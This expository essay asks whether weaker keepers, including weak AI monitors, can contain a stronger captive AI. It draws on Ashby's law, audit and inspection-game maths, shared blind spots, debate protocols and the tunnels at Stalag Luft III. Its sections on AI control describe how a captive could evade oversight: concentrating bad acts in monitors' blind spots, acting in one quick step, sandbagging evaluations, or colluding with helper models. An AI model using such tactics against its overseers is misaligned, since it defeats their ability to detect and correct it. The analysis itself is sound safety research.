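# Whether keepers can offset a capability gap by amplifying themselves

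## What keepers add to themselves, and what counts as a gap

Containment means keeping a person, an animal or a machine inside limits it may try to escape. Keepers often hold someone who outmatches them, as the Allies did in 1945 when they confined the physicist Werner Heisenberg to an English country house full of hidden microphones. They make up the difference by adding guards, listening devices, rules or dogs. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar problem, since their strongest models can produce work that the people checking it struggle to follow. One of their main proposals is to have weaker AI models monitor the stronger ones. Whether such help is enough depends a good deal on what the captive is better at.

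A *keeper* is whoever is responsible for holding or overseeing another party, such as a guard, a zoo or an AI developer. The *captive* is that other party, and an AI model counts as one whether or not it minds its situation. The *capability gap* is how much better the captive is than an unaided keeper at the tasks that decide whether containment holds. *Amplification* is anything that makes the keeper's side more capable. *Restriction* is anything that leaves the captive fewer useful moves, such as a wall, a search rule or a withheld permission.

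Roughly, guards are amplification and bars are restriction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, makes a similar distinction between guards, which notice and respond, and bars, which are a static hardening of the surroundings. A bar doesn't require anyone to be clever during the attempt, but someone must have thought of the route beforehand, and restriction tends to fail where no one did. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of an AI that uses its control of its processor's cooling fan to send hidden signals in Morse code.

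Restricting an AI also makes it less useful. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) sorts containment measures into light, medium and heavy, according to how much they hamper the developer. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) Allowing an AI to answer only multiple-choice questions would stop it from talking its way out, but would also remove most of its usefulness. A prison loses little when its prisoners can do less, but a developer built the AI to do work, and so has more reason to consider amplifying the keepers.

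### Ways of being ahead

A captive may reason better than its keeper and plan further ahead. Or it may have more specialist knowledge, as when a person tries to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) calls such a review impractical and perhaps impossible.

A captive doesn't need unusual ability to have plenty of time and motivation. A prisoner can spend years thinking about one lock, while the guard has a whole building to think about. An AI's advantage in time often comes from speed. A model may finish all of its harmful actions before anyone has read the first one, a problem Carlsmith calls oversight latency.

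Keepers can also be outnumbered. Prisoners usually outnumber the guards on shift, and an AI model takes more actions than its developers can read. Checking a random sample only partly makes up for this. If the keepers check a random tenth of a model's actions, and the model needs only three bad actions to succeed, the chance that they check none of the three is 0.9³, or about 73%.

Finally, a captive can have help from outside. Said (2023), in *The El Chapo model of AI containment*, points to the Mexican drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who kept running the Sinaloa cartel from prison through surrogates and bribed nearly everyone there to escape. Said worries that AI models have far wider contacts than Guzmán did, since anyone on the internet can start a conversation with a chatbot, while the prison let Guzmán talk to only a few people outside.

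### What each kind of help supplies

Keepers can answer with several kinds of amplification, which supply rather different things:

- People supply hours and attention, and sometimes expertise that the first guard lacked.
- Instruments supply senses and memory. A microphone hears the conversation that stops when a guard walks in, and a recording lets someone else listen later.
- Procedures supply decisions that somebody made in advance, with time to think, so that the guard at the gate does not have to make them under pressure.
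- Trained animals supply senses that people lack, above all smell.
- Helper models, meaning AI systems that work for the keeper, supply reading and judgement at a volume no human staff could manage.

Procedures can help keepers contain a captive who argues well. Babcock and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI in a box and persuaded people playing the gatekeeper to let him out, although they had a monetary incentive not to. Others replicated the result. A better-informed gatekeeper might have held out longer, but a rule that nobody converses with the captive avoids the argument altogether. Babcock and colleagues suggest that above some level of intelligence, an untrusted AI should have no two-way conversations.

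Most of these means add coverage, letting the keeper see more, for longer, but they help less if he would not understand what he saw. Ten guards with the same training may all overlook the same trick. This is a *shared blind spot*, something all the watchers miss for the same reason, so adding watchers does not help. Amplifiers can also switch sides, as El Chapo's guards did when he paid them. Carlsmith raises the same problem for helper models, which might approve bad actions by the AI they oversee, and he thinks the danger grows as both become more capable.

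### The gap that decides the outcome

The gap that matters is in skill at escaping or at deceiving the keepers, which general intelligence only partly predicts. Heisenberg knew more physics than his guards, but that would not have helped him get over a wall.

Two studies offer some direct evidence on whether intelligence helps people deceive. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* (Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues, 2023) tested 400 people in Poland. Each took a test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and made four statements on divisive topics, two true and two false, half of them spoken and half written. Raters then judged how believable the texts and transcripts were. Intelligence explained about 3% of the variation in ratings of the spoken statements and had no significant effect on ratings of the written ones. In *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry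 and Bird, 2013), 51 adults competed for cash prizes by lying to each other and trying to detect each other's lies. The better liars were also better at detecting lies, and the skill seemed to be independent of IQ, though only 31 of the players took an IQ test.

These results support only limited conclusions, because the lies were about opinions, little was at stake, and the players all fell within the ordinary human range. They don't show how keepers would fare against a captive far outside that range. They do suggest that a keeper should choose guards for their skill at this particular contest rather than for general cleverness. Most people need help detecting lies. Wright and colleagues report that unaided judges are right about 54% of the time and recognise only about 40% of lies.

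In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a study of oversight games between AI models, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) model general ability and skill at a given contest separately. They assume that below some minimum, more general ability doesn't improve skill, as with toddlers at chess. Above that minimum, skill rises linearly with general ability, more steeply in some contests than in others, until it levels off at a second threshold because there is nothing left to learn.

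Engels and colleagues' test case was a counting game. Two players take turns to raise a count by one to four, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 cannot lose, since the opponent must then say a number from 17 to 20, and the same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 safe numbers to stop on. They had language models write programs to play the game, and the ratings roughly followed the predicted shape, levelling off once models had found the winning strategy. After that, a cleverer opponent has no advantage. If a keeper can turn containment into a contest of this kind, the size of the captive's general lead stops mattering, though it is unclear whether any real prison or computer system is that simple.

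### Putting a number on it

The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess players, gives a common scale for such gaps. Only the difference between two ratings means anything. If the stronger side is ahead by $D$ points, the weaker side wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

Two sides with equal ratings each win half the time. The weaker side wins about 36% of the time at a gap of 100 points, about 24% at 200, 1 time in 11 at 400, and 1 time in 101 at 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker side by ten. The choice of 400 is a convention from chess.

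The formula can also measure how much amplification helps a keeper. If a keeper who used to win 1 contest in 11 wins half of them after getting an assistant, the assistant added 400 points to the keeper's rating. Engels and colleagues give each AI model two ratings, one for guarding and one for escaping, because the same model may be good at one and poor at the other. The formula's $D$ is the captive's escaping rating minus the keeper's guarding rating, so it can be negative even when the captive is much more intelligent than the keeper, if the rules favour the guard enough.

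Ratings compare players within one pool, so a 400-point gap in chess is not equivalent to a 400-point gap in smuggling. The formula also covers only a single contest, and a captive may get many attempts. A keeper who is 400 points ahead still loses 1 attempt in 11. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all ten out of ten is (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39%. At 800 points ahead, it is about 91%.

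### The proposal for AI

In the AI version, developers have a strong model do the work but do not fully trust it. A *trusted monitor*, which is a weaker model that they believe is not working against them, checks each action and scores how suspicious it looks. Humans cannot closely check, or *audit*, every action, so they audit the highest-scoring ones and block or undo what they can.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the monitoring of smarter untrusted systems by weaker trusted ones as a research frontier. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends treating a model like an untrusted insider at a company, with a monitor that needs little compute passing the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable monitors. Companies have begun to build such systems. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens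 AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's current system runs from simple detectors through reviewer models and investigating agents to human responders. Developers can combine monitoring with restriction, and the principles for AI agents in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include both human oversight and least privilege (giving a system only the access its task requires).

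An earlier version of Carlsmith's essay, *Option control*, sets out two broad ways the arrangement can fail. Somebody may check a bad action and fail to recognise it, or nobody may check it in time because the keepers sampled too little or acted too late. More computing power should help with the second problem but does not obviously help with the first. Developers trust the monitor largely because it is weak, which also makes it more likely to miss bad actions. Carlsmith's standard examples of trusted labour are humans and very weak models such as GPT-4. *Nested oversight* tries to get around this weakness with a chain in which each overseer vouches for a somewhat stronger system, which then oversees the next.

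### Two views of the keeper's chances

The hopeful view is that the keeper has an advantage because it sets the rules. It chooses where the captive is held, what the captive may touch and who checks it, so it can start with an overwhelming advantage even over a cleverer captive. Engels and colleagues advise designing oversight so that the keeper starts ahead and benefits more from added intelligence than the captive does. Babcock and colleagues think that no existing security tool is enough by itself but that layers of them could help considerably, since an alarm may catch an AI that has broken the first layer before it gets through the next. The keeper can also learn from failed escape attempts, which the captive may not survive.

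Although Yampolskiy co-wrote that 2016 paper, he takes the other side in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), arguing that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled and that limits on what it can do are at best a temporary measure. On this view, a more capable mind will eventually find what the keeper missed. Carlsmith explains why one might think so. A superhuman strategy could be one that no human would have thought of, so nobody would have prepared a defence against it, or one that no human would recognise while it was under way, so human monitors would not catch it. The keeper would then need superhuman help, and some people suspect that only another superintelligent AI, which would need a keeper of its own, could provide it. Carlsmith finds this suspicion worryingly plausible but not obviously right, and expects methods of this kind to do the most good before superintelligence arrives.

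Some of this disagreement is about what keepers are expected to achieve. Yampolskiy deliberately takes the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and argues that partial safety is no safety when humanity's survival is at stake. One can accept this and still believe that good keepers could hold a captive that is 400 points ahead. He himself concedes that a good confinement protocol might give researchers a little more time. Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026) reports that in Seoul in September 2026 he set a much higher bar for real control, which would require predicting a system's specific actions. Prison wardens can't predict their inmates' specific actions either, yet prisons mostly succeed in holding them.

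The harder part of the dispute is whether keepers can measure the gap. Babcock and colleagues point out that testing whether an AI is safe to test may itself be unsafe, and Carlsmith adds that a model might underperform on purpose. A keeper who measures the gap wrongly may believe they have an advantage when they don't.

There are two questions. One is whether amplification can close a given gap, say 400 points, in a contest that resembles real containment. The other is whether it can keep the gap closed as the captive improves. Closing the gap once does not show that it can be kept closed. A prisoner's abilities change little over a sentence, so a prison can solve its problem once and then maintain the solution. But if a developer's next model gains another 400 points at escaping, the developer has to find another 400 points of help, or a contest in which the extra ability no longer helps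 the model.

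## What theory says a weaker keeper needs

Four pieces of mathematics are relevant to which kinds of help can work for a developer trying to gain 400 points. Most of them predate any AI capable enough to need containment. Each holds only under its own assumptions, which a capable captive will try to break.

### Enough responses for the captive's moves

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby supplied the oldest of the four in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control in animals and machines. He imagines a game in which one player, the source of disturbance, picks a row of a table, and the other, the regulator, sees the row and then picks a column. The cell where they cross is the outcome, which the regulator tries to keep the same whatever row is picked. If no column contains the same outcome twice, then giving the same reply to two different rows always produces different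 outcomes. In that case, with $r$ rows and $c$ columns, the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below $r/c$.

In the proof, the regulator must use a new column for each new row to hold the outcome at a single value. After $c$ rows it has used every column, so the next row forces a new outcome.

If the captive has 64 moves and the keeper has 8 distinct responses, at least 64/8 = 8 outcomes remain. In bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice, the captive has 6, the keeper has 3, and 3 are left over. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. The keeper can get down to one outcome by increasing its responses to 64 (amplification) or by removing 56 of the captive's moves (restriction). It can also combine the two methods. For example, halving the moves and doubling the responses leaves 32/16 = 2 outcomes. Taking a bit from the captive has the same effect as giving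 a bit to the keeper, so the choice between them depends on which is easier.

Walls enter through the rule about columns. If a single response deals with four different moves in the same way, the minimum falls from 8 outcomes to 64/(8 × 4) = 2. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell reduces many kinds of blow to nothing much, with a fencer, who wears no armour and has to answer each thrust. In the formula of the encyclopaedia entry *The Law of Requisite Variety*, the shell is a constant $K$, which comes off the captive's variety before the keeper has done anything:

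$$V(\text{outcomes}) \geq V(\text{moves}) - V(\text{responses}) - K$$

The law follows from counting, so no experiment could refute it, but it can easily fail to settle a real case. It sets only a minimum number of responses, and a keeper with 64 responses may have the wrong ones. It also counts outcomes without regard to whether they are acceptable, which is all a keeper cares about. A prison, for example, can let its inmates spend the afternoon in a hundred different ways as long as none of them leads to escape.

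Ashby's more demanding assumption is that the regulator sees the move and finishes responding before it takes effect, like a mouse that reaches its hole before the cat's claws arrive. Where that is impossible, he thinks the regulator can either speed up its messages or accept imperfect control. A keeper who reads a model's actions an hour late is in this position, and probably does worse than the best result Ashby's law allows.

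Ashby also puts the law in terms of communication, saying that nobody can regulate more than they can hear about and answer. One of his exercises has a general facing ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers keep him informed, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, while the divisions' variety totals ten million, so however skilled the general is, he can hear about less than 6% of what he would have to counter.

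### Borrowed selection

Guards are usually in the general's position, yet most prisons keep their prisoners in. Ashby explains such cases by arguing that the disturbances vary less than they seem to. A device with three correct responses can handle three kinds of disturbance arriving 400 times, even though they can come in $3^{400}$ different orders. Someone who finds a regularity of this kind can build a machine to exploit it. Suppose a bath's temperature needs correcting up or down 100 times a day for a year, which takes 36,500 bits of correction. If choosing and building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits, the owner has multiplied his effort by about 36.

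Another of Ashby's examples is closer to the keeper's problem. Twenty men have to keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They may be unable to do this by hand, but they may well manage as mechanics looking after 2,000 air-conditioners. The extra capacity comes partly from whoever designed the machines and partly from the rooms, since each air-conditioner measures its own room's temperature without going through a mechanic. Ashby acknowledges that this capacity is borrowed and that an amplifier, viewed from the inside, creates nothing.

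In the same year, Ashby applied the idea to thinking in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956). He argues that solving a problem largely means selecting the right answer from the possible ones, and that people can arrange for something else to do most of the selecting. In his example, an employer makes a one-bit choice between two plumbers, and a secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which takes 15.6 bits. A workman with machinery commands about ten thousand times the power of his own muscles, and Ashby remarks that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

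In its simplest form, the theoretical case for helper models is that a keeper only has to choose what does the selecting, not do it. But Ashby's machine has a weakness that matters a good deal when there is a captive, who, unlike a cold draught acting on a thermostat, might tamper with the sensor or adapt to the regulator. The machine tries one state of the world after another and stops when the information it receives indicates that the goal has been met. If the captive can alter that information, the machine stops early and the keeper wrongly believes the goal has been met.

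The management theorist Stafford Beer built on Ashby's law in the 1970s, sorting management tools into amplifiers, which enlarge what a manager can do, and attenuators, which reduce the variety that reaches the manager. shiftN's *Systems Library* quotes his complaint that the occasional vote "is not a big enough variety amplifier". A vote between two parties carries one bit every few years. A keeper who can only approve or stop a model's work also conveys one bit per decision, though he can decide more often.

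Attenuators need more care than amplifiers. A monitor's suspicion score reduces a long record of actions to one number, which gives the keeper a manageable amount to read. Unlike a restriction, the score leaves the captive with every move it had before and only hides those moves from the keeper. This is safe to the extent that the score preserves the differences between moves that matter.

### The arithmetic of audits

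Keepers who can't answer every act can still look hard at some of them. Let them audit a random share $f$ of what the captive does, and let an audit of a bad act recognise it with probability $d$. If the captive commits $k$ bad acts and the audits are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - fd)^k$$

With $f$ = 2% and $d$ = 0.8, the keepers catch a single bad act 1.6% of the time and at least one of a hundred about 80% of the time. Random auditing therefore works against a captive who has to misbehave often, such as a prisoner who smuggles every week or a model that spoils its work a little at a time, but it is close to useless against one decisive act. Even against frequent misbehaviour, the keepers have to be able to absorb some damage, because the first bad act they catch is, on average, the 62nd or 63rd.

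Audits catch far more bad acts when a crude watcher chooses what to audit, as a trusted monitor does, than when the choice is random. If the watcher places 60% of bad acts in the audited 2%, and an audit recognizes a bad act 80% of the time, the chance of catching any one bad act is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. That is thirty times the chance with the same number of random audits. If the acts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 73% after two bad acts and 86% after three, and the average captive commits about two by the time it is caught.

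A watcher that puts 60% of bad acts in the top 2% of scores may be less crude than it sounds, though. If the scores of harmless and bad acts follow bell curves of the same width, the watcher has to score bad acts 2.3 standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average. That is a large gap if the captive is trying to make its bad acts look ordinary.

The audits also take a lot of labour. If a model takes a million actions a day, auditing 2% of them means 20,000 audits, and at five minutes each they would occupy about 208 people working eight-hour days. If twenty of the million actions are bad and the watcher flags twelve of them for audit, only about one in 1,700 of the actions people review is bad. People probably wouldn't keep recognising 80% of bad actions when they are that rare.

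### Inspecting someone who counts the visits

The formula also assumes that the timing of bad acts is unrelated to the timing of audits. In *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), Avenhaus and Krieger use this assumption to distinguish quality control, where faults happen by accident, from inspection games, where someone chooses when to break the rules. They think the first such game in the open literature was probably *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), by the American mathematician Melvin Dresher. His inspector may examine a fixed number of things, such as products from an assembly line or earth tremors that might be nuclear tests. Dresher also notes that the other side may tamper with the population being sampled. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, surveys how the subject later spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

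Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalizes Dresher's game. The inspector has fewer inspections than periods, the other side can see each inspection, and the inspector catches a violation only by inspecting in the same period. In an example with ten days, one inspection and one intended violation, the violator gains 1 by getting away with it and loses 1 if caught, and the inspector's payoffs are the reverse.

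An inspector might draw lots so that each day has a 1 in 10 chance of the visit. The violator can then wait for the visit and act the next day. This works unless the visit falls on the last day, so his expected gain is 0.9. The inspector's best schedule is to visit on the first day with probability 1/11 and, if he has not yet visited, on the second with probability 1/10, on the third with probability 1/9, and so on up to 1/3 on the ninth and certainty on the tenth. This reduces the violator's expected gain to 9/11, or about 0.82.

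A single visit doesn't achieve much, then, even with the best timing. With two visits the violator's expected gain falls to 0.64, and with five to 0.20. The best schedule always keeps something in reserve. With five visits for ten days, the inspector uses one on the first day only about 40% of the time, because a visit no longer deters once the violator has seen it. A severe penalty can substitute for extra visits. If the penalty for getting caught is 10 instead of 1, a single visit lowers the expected gain to 0.45, slightly less than with three visits at the old penalty. This only works if the captive has something to lose, and it is unclear what that would be for an AI model.

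Von Stengel's most useful result for keepers is that the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the other side plans or on whether one has already succeeded unseen. This matters because a keeper usually knows neither. The result assumes that an inspection always detects a violation that happens during it, and that the game ends at the first catch.

Inspections can also deter misbehaviour. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's examples, a violator profits for every period that a violation stays hidden, and a final inspection after four periods is certain to find it. If that is the only inspection, the penalty must exceed four periods' profit to deter him. The inspector can add one surprise visit, which comes after the first period with probability 1/3, after the second with probability 1/2 and after the third with probability 1/6. The violator's expected profit is then 11/6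 periods' worth, or about 1.8, whichever of the first three periods he starts in, so the penalty needed to deter him falls by more than half.

Announcing a random inspection schedule helps the keeper in some games but not in others. Avenhaus and Krieger note that when one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, announcing the probabilities changes nothing, provided the actual dates stay random. Arms inspection is a different kind of game, because the inspector and the treaty member both lose something when a violation comes to light. In that game, von Stengel finds that an inspector who publicly commits to the random schedule does better, since the other side then obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. Avenhaus and Krieger expect such an advantage mainly where false alarms are unavoidable.

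Even a high $P$ doesn't help if the audit comes too late. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, sets its detection deadlines by how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, these range from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. Carlsmith's oversight latency is the same problem with a much shorter deadline.

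### Watchers who miss the same things

Keepers who worry about a watcher's mistakes usually add more watchers. If three watchers each miss 30% of bad acts and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same act only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time.

The word "independent" carries the whole result. Suppose that of the 30 points each watcher misses, 20 come from a shared blind spot. The other 80% of acts are visible in principle, and each watcher independently overlooks one in eight of those, which makes up the remaining 10 points. The chance that all three miss is then

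$$0.2 + 0.8 \times (1/8)^3 \approx 0.202$$

The second watcher cuts the miss rate from 30% to about 21%, the third cuts it to 20.2%, and adding more never gets it below 20%. Measured by miss rate, the three watchers are equivalent to about one and a third independent ones.

A keeper should therefore sometimes hire the worse candidate. If a fourth watcher misses half of everything, but independently of the blind spot the others share, the joint miss rate falls to about 10%. Adding a hundred more watchers of the original type would leave it at 20%. This is a reason to mix people, instruments and dogs. It also suggests that a staff of monitors all derived from one AI model is weaker than its size implies.

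The figures above all assume that a single alarm is enough to start an audit. If keepers act only when at least two of three independent watchers agree, they miss 21.6% of bad acts instead of 2.7%, but they also get fewer false alarms. When one alarm is enough, three watchers who each raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless acts will together flag nearly 3% of them, which is more than the 2% that the keepers in the earlier example could audit.

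A keeper can test for a shared blind spot by planting bad acts and counting how many two watchers both miss. Out of 200 planted acts, independent watchers would both miss about 18, while the watchers described here would both miss 42 or 43. But the test covers only acts the keeper could think of, so it won't reveal a blind spot that the keeper shares with the watchers.

The 20% may also be optimistic, because it assumes that bad acts fall into the blind spot by chance, as faults do in quality control. That assumption suits a captive who doesn't know the watchers very well, but a captive who finds the blind spot can put every bad act there, and the watchers will miss all of them.

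### Checking a claim one could not have worked out

Everything so far assumes that a watcher who looks at a bad act has a fair chance of recognising it. When the captive is much more capable, this is the most doubtful assumption. Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem, called *interactive proofs*, since the 1980s. A prover with unlimited computing power, who may lie, makes a claim. A verifier with very little computing power questions the prover and decides whether to believe the claim.

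A simple case shows how this can work. A colour-blind keeper has two balls that look identical to him, and a captive claims that one is red and the other green. The keeper puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped. If the colours differ, the captive can answer correctly every time, but if they are the same, the captive can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. After enough correct answers, the keeper can be justifiably confident of a difference he can't see. He has to repeat the test and keep the coin toss secret, because a captive who could see his hands would know whether he had swapped even if the balls were the same colour.

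The technique that gave the field its power, the sum-check protocol, catches lies in long calculations. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced it around 1990. The prover claims to know the total of a formula over every combination of, say, 30 yes-or-no variables, which is about a billion terms. It goes roughly like this:

1. The prover states how the total depends on the first variable alone, as a short polynomial.
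2. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. The verifier picks a random number, puts it in place of the first variable, and asks the prover to justify the resulting value in the same way, using the second variable.
4. After 30 rounds every variable has a random value, and the verifier evaluates the original formula once, at that single point.

If the total was false, the first polynomial must be false too, or it would fail the addition check. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so at a random point the prover will almost certainly have another false value to defend. This repeats each round until the verifier can check the value unaided. With arithmetic modulo a prime near $2^{61}$, the chance that a false total passes all 30 rounds is at most $90/2^{61}$, or about 4 in $10^{17}$.

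Adi Shamir then proved that a verifier of this kind can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes a very long time. In principle, then, a keeper can check the work of a far more capable captive. But the method requires a claim that can be written exactly as a sum of polynomials, and nobody knows how to write "this plan is in our interest" in that form.

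### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, in *AI safety via debate* (2018), tried to extend the idea to questions that people judge in ordinary language. Two AI systems, each rewarded for winning, take turns arguing for different answers, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Their central hypothesis is that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game.

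Chess illustrates why a second AI might help. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from some position within 50 moves. A judge who knows only the rules can't search all the possible games. But if one perfect player takes White and another takes Black, the judge only has to follow their one game and see who won. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only a limited amount of checking gets correct answers to any question in PSPACE. With a single adviser who presents evidence, the same judge is limited to NP, which appears to be a much smaller class and contains problems whose answers come with a short proof.

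Another example is a claimed total for a ledger with about a million lines. The claimant gives subtotals for the two halves, and the opponent says which one is wrong. They split that half again, and after 20 rounds a single line is left for the judge to look up. Ashby had calculated that someone who could halve the possibilities once a second in this way would find one particular atom in the visible universe in just over four minutes. He had to assume that something could always indicate which half to search next, and in a debate the opponent does that.

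The trouble begins when the opponent doesn't know which half is wrong either. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Imagine a debater who falsely claims that a huge number is prime, on the ground that there are no divisors in this range, none in that range, and so on for a thousand ranges. The opponent may have a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, but that test doesn't produce a divisor. So the opponent knows that one of the thousand steps is false and can't say which. If he picks one at random for the judge to check, he finds the flaw 1 time in 1,000, and the debate has become an audit with $f$ = 0.1%. (For this particular claim the judge could simply run the test. In most arguments there isn't one.)

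Later versions have fixed parts of the theory. The 2018 proof allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power, which no real AI has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest debater with exponentially more. The protocols require an argument that people could in principle check step by step.

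The same three researchers addressed obfuscation in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other assigns a probability to each instead of having to identify the false one. The first must then pick a probability to challenge and say whether it is too high or too low. An honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses if the argument is stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change its conclusion much. Many good arguments are probably stable in this sense, but a long chain of deductions in which every step must hold is not.

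*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) finds that, for all problems debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits a judge has to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the problem adds a roughly fixed amount of reading. If the premises hold, this is about the most favourable result a theory could offer a weak keeper.

Several of those premises are shaky outside mathematics. The judge has to be right about the last small step, and if people have a systematic weakness there, both debaters will learn to steer the debate towards it. The debaters have to be real opponents, and two copies of one model may not be, because they might both prefer a certain answer. Training has to produce debaters good enough to find the flaws that exist. How well judges do with actual debaters has to be tested by experiment. The safety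 case that Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues sketched for debate in 2025 also requires a setting that tolerates some errors, because debate gives at best a system that is honest most of the time.

### What the results imply together

The four results interact. A shared blind spot particularly weakens the audit formula because it limits what keepers gain from repetition, their main advantage. Suppose again that keepers audit 2% of acts at random and recognise 80% of the bad ones they audit. If each audit of a bad act has an independent 20% chance of missing it, keepers catch at least one of a hundred bad acts 80% of the time, and at least one of a thousand almost always. Now suppose instead that auditors can never recognise 20% of the methods, and that the captive settles on one method without knowing which are safe. The chance of catching a single bad act is still 1.6%, but the chance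 of catching at least one of a hundred falls to 69%. For a thousand it is about 80%, and further repetition cannot raise it above that.

An interactive proof or a debate could help an auditor see what they would not have recognised alone, but only for claims that break down into steps someone can check. Watchers with different weaknesses also help, and the keeper can use them without a theory of what the captive is doing. Amplification should therefore work best when the captive's acts are checkable, the captive has to repeat them, and the watchers don't all fail in the same places. When all three conditions hold, the keeper can be far weaker than the captive and still hold it.

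The hard case is a single act that does immediate harm and that no available watcher would recognise. Here $k$ is 1 and $d$ is near zero, so more audits or more watchers of the same kind help little. The remaining option in Ashby's inequality is to make the act impossible beforehand, which requires someone to have thought of it.

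## Wartime camps and bugged houses: case histories of outmatched guards

In theory, a weaker keeper has some hope, as long as someone notices the captive's moves in time and understands them. Many keepers in the Second World War were weaker than their captives, because armies rarely spared their best people to guard prisoners. The guards at two German camps for captured officers tried to prevent escapes. Keepers at two English country houses used hidden microphones to find out what their prisoners knew, and did remarkably well.

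### Stalag Luft III

The German air force ran Stalag Luft III for captured Allied airmen at Sagan, now in western Poland. It opened in the spring of 1942 and eventually held nearly 11,000 men. The November 1945 edition of *American Prisoners of War in Germany*, a report by the US War Department's Military Intelligence Service, put the German staff at 800, about one for every fourteen prisoners when the camp was fullest. It called the guards fourth-rate troops, either too old for combat or recovering from wounds and long tours.

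The prisoners were mostly officers, who did not have to work, so they had years to think about getting out. Many had technical training. They were also well motivated. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, Roger Bushell, who led the largest escape, believed that every captured officer had a moral duty to try. A mass escape would also force Germany to use troops to hunt for the escapers.

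*Camp History of Stalag Luft III (Sagan)*, an account of the prisoners' escape organisation, includes a translated charge sheet that German prosecutors drew up in 1944 against the commandant and ten others. It shows how understaffed camp security was. The camp was supposed to have three security officers, but from June 1943 to February 1944 it had one, Captain Broili, who was about 61 and had some 5,000 prisoners to deal with.

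The Germans had planned their restrictions carefully. Tunnels were likely to collapse in the sandy ground, and freshly dug sand was easy to spot because it was bright yellow and the surface was grey. The huts stood about 60 centimetres off the ground so that guards could look underneath. Denman adds that the huts had trapdoors in the floors and ceilings for inspections. A double fence with watchtowers, machine guns and searchlights surrounded each compound, and dogs patrolled at night.

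The Germans added people and instruments to these measures. Guards whom the prisoners called ferrets spent the day inside the compounds, crawling under huts, probing the soil with spikes and listening at windows. Microphones buried three metres deep and about thirty metres apart picked up vibrations in the ground, and staff in a listening post monitored them around the clock. The Germans also planted at least one agent among the prisoners.

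### How the prisoners got round the defences

The huts were raised, but their washrooms and stoves rested on solid concrete, which a ferret crawling underneath could not see into. In the spring of 1943, Bushell's committee started three tunnels through this concrete in the North Compound. The prisoners called them Tom, Dick and Harry. Tom began beside a chimney, Dick in a washroom drain and Harry under a stove. The prisoners had learned to avoid wooden floors from an earlier failure in another compound, where a ferret had seen a man climbing down through one. The carpenters made Tom's trapdoor so well that tunnellers reporting for work could not find it until someone pointed it out.

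More than 600 men worked on the project. The sand they dug out was harder to hide than the tunnel entrances. About 200 prisoners carried it in bags inside their trouser legs and dropped it on gardens and paths, where others raked it in. By September 1943 they had disposed of 130 tons in about 18,000 trips. When the ground froze, they packed the sand under the floor of the camp theatre. Prisoners had built the theatre, and the Germans assumed there was no space underneath.

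The diggers dealt with the microphones partly by running the tunnel Harry about nine metres down, six metres below the instruments. They also used screws instead of nails near the microphones and tested how far the noise of their work carried. They had a rough idea of the microphone system because a German security officer who had met some of them at an earlier camp came to tea and told them a good deal about it.

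Each day, prisoners in the East Compound carried a hollow vaulting horse to a spot near the fence and exercised over it for hours while a man inside dug a tunnel. The thump of the vaulters landing masked the sound of the digging. In October 1943 three men crawled out fifteen feet beyond the fence, and all three reached Britain.

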